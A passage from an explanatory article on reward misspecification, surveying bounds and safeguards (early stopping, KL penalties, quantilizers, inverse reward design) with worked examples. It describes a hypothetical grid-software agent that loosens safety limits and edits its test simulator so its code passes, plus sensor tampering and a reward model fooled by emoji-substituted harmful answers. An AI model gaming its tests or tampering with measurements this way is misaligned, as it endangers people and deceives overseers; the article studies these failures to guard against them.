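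(1/a) · [T · log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) · log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

T is the safety threshold. B is the average true reward from the best uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. For each possible outcome, we calculate the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The largest of these averages is a.

If T is 0.5 and B is 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If a is also one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. The largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used had 300,000.

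The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Any single good outcome will probably be out of reach, so the proxy has to identify a good outcome in whatever set is available, which amounts to a long list of alternatives. Marklund and colleagues estimate that for an agent that writes and runs software for a company, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses, and the minimum depends heavily on them.

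Perturbing the proxy adds no bits to this total unless the tester brings in new information about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for code that passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Together these changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Reweighting the two parts of the proxy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent scores well on both, just as tampering scored well on every sensor.

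The same proxy is harmless when the agent is less capable. An agent that acted at random would probably never write a change that the company accepted, so the grid would go on as before. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, an agent of limited capability can beat every uninformed policy with some proxy and some degree of optimisation. This holds provided that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't identify the right degree of optimisation or show that every proxy has one.

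The theorem behind the argument for catastrophe makes strong assumptions, including that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences have patterns, and a proxy that captures a pattern can be right about many outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward, but they still treat the rewards of different groups as independent. They argue that generalising within a group would not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

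The theorem also assumes that which outcomes people value is unrelated to which ones the agent can reach, and that nobody corrects the proxy once the agent starts acting. It does not apply if people can keep revising the proxy as they see what the agent does.

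## What the test is good for and what a guarantee would need

Decision analysts vary the weights in a utility function to see which ones affect a choice. They can then study those weights further and leave the others as rough guesses. The perturbation test works well here because people go on to supply the information that the calculation lacks.

### Finding out what to ask

Planners choosing a site for a clinic score two sites from 0 to 1 on three attributes. The numbers in this example are invented.

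| Attribute | Weight | Site X | Site Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Easy access | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Quiet | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Site X wins, but the planners are unsure of the weights. They raise the weight on access and shrink the other two in proportion, so the weights still add up to 1. Site Y overtakes site X once the weight on access reaches about 0.39. When they vary the weight on quiet in the same way, site X wins at every value from 0 to 1. So they should ask patients how much access matters, but needn't ask about quiet.

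The tipping point depends on which weights shrink. As access gains weight, site Y overtakes at about 0.38 if that weight comes only from cost, and at about 0.42 if it comes only from quiet. *A Practical Procedure for Customizable One-Way Sensitivity Analysis in Additive Value Models* lets the decision maker choose how to spread a change in one weight across the others.

The planners can also calculate what an answer would be worth. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, recommend this measure for health decisions because they think it addresses what the decision maker cares about. Suppose the right weight on access is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. At 0.5, site Y leads by 0.093, so a survey that revealed the weight would improve the result by 0.093 half the time, or 0.046 on average. The planners should pay for this survey if it costs less than that on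 the same scale, but they would gain nothing from one about noise.

A failed perturbation test can be useful in the same way. When two very different plans have almost equal proxy scores, a small error in the proxy can determine which one is chosen, so it may be worth asking someone to judge both plans directly. In the earlier example, plans A and B had proxy scores of 10 and 9.9 but true utilities of 0 and 10, so one such judgement would have raised the true utility by 10.

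### When stability counts as evidence

Although no evidence can make alignment certain, a stable result is some evidence for it if the designer knows, independently of the test, how wrong her proxy might be.

Suppose she knows that no plan's true utility differs from its proxy score by more than e. If one plan's proxy score is more than 2e above every other plan's, that plan also has the highest true utility, so her bound on the regret from choosing it drops from 2e to zero.

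She can also model the errors with a probability distribution. Suppose plan A's proxy score is 1 higher than plan B's, and each plan's true utility is its proxy score plus an independent error that follows a bell curve centred on zero.

| Standard deviation of each error | Chance that A is truly better | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 56% | 2.35 |

The lead is the same in each row, and so is the result of any perturbation test. The lead is strong evidence for plan A if the designer's errors are small, but if they are large, it predicts the better plan only slightly more reliably than a coin toss. A bigger lead would be stronger evidence in every row, so stability adds information once the designer knows the size of her errors.

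### Low average error

The obvious way to measure the errors is to compare the proxy with human judgements on a sample of cases. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, examine how much this comparison guarantees when the proxy is a learned reward model.

They call a source of training data *safe* if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that data leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L. They measure the error as a share of the range of true rewards, and the regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Any data source that gives every action in every state some probability is safe if

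ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · m · L

where γ is the discount factor, a return is a policy's expected total reward, and m is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action in the data.

This guarantee is very hard to meet because m is so small. With a million combinations, m is at most one in a million. The terms involving γ and the two ranges multiply to at most 1/√2, so to guarantee regret below 10%, the average error must be below about one part in 14 million. According to Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof wouldn't relax this requirement much.

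For a fixed ε, many realistic data sources are unsafe. Suppose ε is 1%, and some bad policy uses only actions that make up 0.5% of the data. A reward model could be perfect everywhere else and give those actions the highest possible reward. Its average error would be at most 0.5%, yet the bad policy would be optimal under it. In Fluri's example, a chatbot refuses dangerous requests in ordinary language, but its training data includes hardly any harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model can overrate such answers with little increase in its training error.

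Collecting different data may not help. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which ever take the same action in the same state, then every data source is unsafe, because none can give all of these policies enough probability. With ε at 1%, a hundred such policies are enough.

These are worst-case results. Fluri points out that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and that nobody has yet established how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. But the results do show that a low average error can't be used as e in the 2e bound.

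### Stopping early

If a proxy is good enough at first but misleading later, the designer could stop optimising before true utility falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues show when to stop if the designer knows the largest possible angle between the proxy reward and the true reward.

In the geometry of the three-state example, a policy is a point and a reward function is an arrow. The point's coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first the point can move almost straight along the proxy's arrow, but when it reaches a side of the region, it has to turn and slide along that side.

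Suppose a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's arrow, and the true arrow is at most θ away from the proxy's. In the worst case, the step makes an angle of φ + θ with the true arrow, and true reward falls if this exceeds 90°. The designer should therefore stop when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ · length of the proxy's arrow

because the left-hand side is the arrow's length times cos φ, and cos φ is less than sin θ exactly when φ + θ is more than 90°. Before measuring lengths and angles, Karwowski and colleagues remove any part of the reward that doesn't affect how policies rank.

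For example, suppose the proxy's arrow has length 1 and the point reaches a side that runs at 70° to it. Each unit of movement along that side raises the proxy by cos 70°, or 0.34. If θ is 15°, sin θ is 0.26, which is less than 0.34, so the designer continues. If θ is 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so she stops. The true arrow could then lie anywhere from 40° to 100° from the direction of movement, so by stopping she avoids a possible loss of up to 0.17 in true reward per unit of movement but gives up a possible gain of up to 0.77.

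The researchers tested this on grid worlds and on randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They started from a random true reward and mixed in increasing amounts of another random reward to produce ten proxies at different distances. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. The losses were smaller when θ was small.

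The same paper gives a more flexible method, which searches all policies for the one that does best under the worst true reward within an angle θ of the proxy. It splits each policy's coordinates into a part along the proxy's direction and a part at right angles to it, then rewards the first and penalises the second in proportion to tan θ.

In these experiments the researchers created both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. A designer who doesn't know the true reward has to estimate the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on expert judgements, or on what is known about the method and data behind a learned reward. If she overestimates the angle, training stops too soon, but true reward still doesn't fall. If she underestimates it, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Small mistakes can matter, since in the three-state example less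 than one degree separated a reward that led to the best policy from one that led to the worst.

A tester could perturb the proxy by up to 5°, 15° and 30° and find the angle at which continuing becomes risky. She would then know how accurate her estimate of the true reward needs to be and when more information about it would be useful. Karwowski and colleagues propose using their theorems this way, with an algorithm that improves its estimate of the reward during training.

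### Penalties for leaving a familiar policy

Developers of language models often subtract a penalty when a model moves away from its original behaviour. With a *reference policy* π₀ and a new policy π, they maximise

E_π[U] − (1/β) · KL(π, π₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger β makes the penalty weaker.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this is equivalent to playing against an opponent who may change the rewards within a certain set. For a choice among actions a, a true utility V is in the set if

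Σ π₀(a) · e^(β(U(a) − V(a))) ≤ 1

An agent that acts over many steps must satisfy this condition in every state. For any V in the set, the policy has a guaranteed minimum:

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − (1/β) · KL(π, π₀)

The opponent can't lower every reward at once. If one action becomes worse than the proxy indicates, another action in the same state has to become better.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, with proxy rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy chooses each half the time.

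| Penalty | β | Chance of choosing A | Limit on how far V can fall below U for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.1 | 52% | 6.9 |
| Moderate | 1 | 73% | 0.69 |
| Weak | 10 | 99.995% | 0.069 |

A strong penalty makes the guarantee cover large errors, but the agent then hardly uses the proxy. With a weak penalty, the agent nearly always picks A, and the guarantee covers only small errors. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same trade-off in a grid world where an agent gained 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water.

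This equivalence nearly turns a perturbation test into a guarantee. The designer knows exactly which perturbations the policy can withstand and how well it will do under the worst of them. But she still has to show that V is in the set, and a large error on a rare action is enough to put V outside it.

Suppose a language model gives a certain harmful answer with probability one in a billion. The reward model overrates this answer by 25 and gives every other answer a proxy reward of 0. The average error over the model's usual answers is only 0.000000025. With β at 1, the penalised policy gives the harmful answer about 98.6% of the time, because e²⁵ is about 72 billion. The sum in the condition is about 73, but the condition requires it to be at most 1.

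Fluri's summary gives a similar theorem. It applies if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability. A reward model can then predict people's choices well on the reference policy's answers, but training on it can still produce a policy with high regret, even with the KL penalty. Fluri expects real language models to meet this condition because they give tiny probabilities to most possible answers.

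Whether a limit on divergence also limits the damage depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ under the reference policy, a policy at a divergence of K is overrated by at most σ√(2K) on average, apart from any constant bias. If the errors follow a power law, the average of e^(β · error) is infinite for every β above zero, so V is never in the set and no such bound exists.

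In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, an error exceeds x with probability x^−2.5 for every x above 1. We also assume that true utility lies between 0 and 1. A policy can follow the reference policy most of the time and, with a small probability s, pick an outcome whose error exceeds x.

| x | s | KL divergence, at most | Rise in average error | Change in true utility, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 17 | 0.01 |
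| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 1,667 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 166,667 | 0.0001 |

As x grows, the proxy score rises without bound while the policy gets closer to the reference policy. If the designer strictly limits the divergence between the two policies, the optimiser can therefore achieve an enormous score with almost no real improvement.

A fixed-weight penalty is more dangerous. With β at 1, choosing only outcomes with errors above a million raises the proxy by about 1.7 million and incurs a penalty of only about 35. The optimiser will therefore choose the outcomes with the largest errors, and true utility will depend on what those outcomes happen to be like. A real reward model has a highest possible score, so the average of e^(β · error) is finite, but it can still be far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

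### Quantilizers

The policies in the last table barely change the KL divergence, but the one where x is a million makes some outcomes about a trillion times as likely as before. A designer could instead limit how many times as likely a policy can make any outcome. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer* that does this. MIRI summarised her paper in *New paper* (2015).

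A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of actions, such as those people would probably take. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top share q. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%, so it makes no action more than 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. If harm can't be negative, the average harm is also at most 100 times the base distribution's average. In general the factor is 1/q, regardless of which actions are harmful or how harmful they are.

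Suppose one in every 10,000 plans from the water company's engineers would involve tampering with the sensors. Those plans have the highest proxy score, so they are always in the top group.

| How the company chooses | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|
| As its engineers would | 0.01% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.1% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1% |
| Maximiser | 100% |

A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that best-of-n is simpler and almost as good. Best-of-n makes no action more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so n takes the place of 1/q in the guarantee. At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tested, the guarantee would have allowed up to 60,000 times the base distribution's average harm. The comment also restates Taylor's theorem that no method can do better than a quantilizer if all we know about the harm is that its average under the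 base distribution is below some level.

The assumption that the base distribution does little harm has to be based on experience of how people or systems have acted. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to accept this assumption when the base distribution comes from the person who wrote the reward. That person may forget some possible failures, but is unlikely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves. The estimate of how often the base distribution leads to harm still has to be roughly right. If the engineers would tamper in one of every 100 plans, the 0.01-quantilizer always tampers.

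MIRI warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If the water company uses the 0.01-quantilizer for a new decision every day, the chance of at least one case of tampering within 100 days is about 63%, compared with 1% for its engineers.

An agent that only has to reach some target might do so by building a maximiser and handing the decision over to it. Quantilizers may also avoid this problem, since a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people hardly ever would.

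### Treating the proxy as evidence

The designer can also treat the proxy as evidence about the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that people write a reward with particular situations in mind. The proxy is therefore good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others.

They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If a true reward w would give the behaviour produced by the proxy an expected utility of G(w), then

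P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · e^(cG(w)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the proxy, and c measures the designer's skill. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. If two rewards give the same scores to the behaviour that these proxies produce in training, they have the same likelihood, however much they differ elsewhere.

The test case for inverse reward design is a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer forgets that lava exists. The test map is 5% lava. A robot that follows the proxy reward literally may drive straight through it. A robot that uses inverse reward design can infer that a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so it can't rule out such a penalty.

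This differs from a perturbation test because the alternatives needn't be close to the proxy. The weight on lava can be any value that the prior P(w) allows, since nothing in training limits it.

The robot's next action depends on how it uses its uncertainty. Suppose a route over lava saves 2 units, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises average reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with the average ignores the uncertainty that the method found. Their robot plans for the worst of a sample of possible rewards, which makes the shortcut worth −8, so it goes around the lava.

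A cautious robot also avoids new things that would have been good, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers expect that solving this will depend on asking the designer further questions.

Worst-case planning also reintroduces the problem of where to set zero. If the robot measures rewards relative to one option, that option always scores 0, and the robot will choose it unless an alternative is better under every reward in the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results with the average behaviour in the training environment. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

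A robot using inverse reward design drove into lava less often than one that followed the proxy literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. The robot using inverse reward design did worse because the labels are a non-linear function of the measurements, and it had to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour while also working out how uncertain that reward was.

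The method can work well only if the prior includes something close to the true reward. If every reward in the prior is a weighted average of the water company's three sensor readings, tampering still scores best, even when the robot plans for the worst case. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidate true rewards needn't come from the same set as the proxies, so a designer can write a simple proxy while the system considers more complicated goals. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes policies that favor states where the possible rewards vary little. These policies have the same limitation, because the sampled rewards can't differ over an attribute that none of them includes.

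### Putting the uncertainty into the utility function

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that ordinary expected utility maximisation can avoid many Goodhart failures if the utility function reflects everything the designer knows, including what she is unsure about.

The council could do this with flood defences. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that their weight w is 0 and a 10% chance that w is 10. The expected weight is 1, so the best plan is (4, 4, 4).

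| Plan | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = 10 | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6, 0) | 0 | 30.09 | 3.01 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 0.90 | 10.99 | 1.91 |

The council has no more evidence about w than before. It does better because it has stopped treating an uncertain weight as zero.

Armstrong's example has 1,005 attributes and a budget of 1,000. The agent knows that people care about 5 of them and about 100 of the rest, but not which 100. If it maximises the average of the 5 known attributes, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the others. If it maximises the expected average of all 105, it also spends something on the others, though less, because each has only a one-in-ten chance of mattering. But it still leaves some of the unknown attributes close to zero because they cost 40 times as much to improve.

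Armstrong objects that this ignores the further knowledge that losing even one important attribute could be disastrous. He replaces the average with the lowest value among the 105 attributes. When only a few attributes are hard to raise, the agent gambles that people don't care about any of them. With 40 hard ones, the chance that people care about at least one is about 99%, so the agent raises all 1,005 to almost the same level. A softer version of the minimum would allow less cautious trade-offs.

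The agent needs a list of attributes people might care about, with probabilities, and Armstrong calls making this list an important challenge. In his example people always want more of an attribute, but in practice the agent might not know whether they want more or less. A commenter objected that the method doesn't cover cases where optimisation changes how the known attributes behave. Another suspected there are too many attributes for the calculation to be practical. Armstrong accepted that the example doesn't cover adversaries or changes in people's values.

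A perturbation test with large weights, like the council's test of flood defences, can help the designer decide which attributes to ask people about first. The designer then gets the probabilities from people's answers.

### The premise behind each guarantee

Each method in this table depends on at least one premise about the true utility or about the harm that a familiar policy does.

| Method | What it guarantees | Premise it requires | Does a perturbation test supply the premise? |
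|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the largest error | Regret of at most 2e | U and V differ by at most e at every outcome an available plan can produce | No |
| Low average error (Fluri and colleagues) | Regret below a chosen limit | Comparisons with the true reward that cover every action in every state, and a very small error | No |
| Early stopping (Karwowski and colleagues) | True reward doesn't fall during training | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | No, but it can show how accurate the limit must be |
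| KL penalty (Brekelmans and colleagues) | True reward at least as high as the penalised proxy score | V lies in the set of reward changes that the penalty covers | No |
| Quantilizer (Taylor) | Average harm at most 1/q times that of the base distribution | A base distribution that does little harm | No |
| Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | No fixed limit on regret, but a cautious plan where training left the reward uncertain | A prior that includes something close to the true reward, and a realistic model of the designer's mistakes | No |
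| Uncertainty in the utility function (Armstrong) | The highest expected true utility, given the stated probabilities | A list of the attributes that might matter, with sound probabilities | No, but it can show which attributes to ask about |
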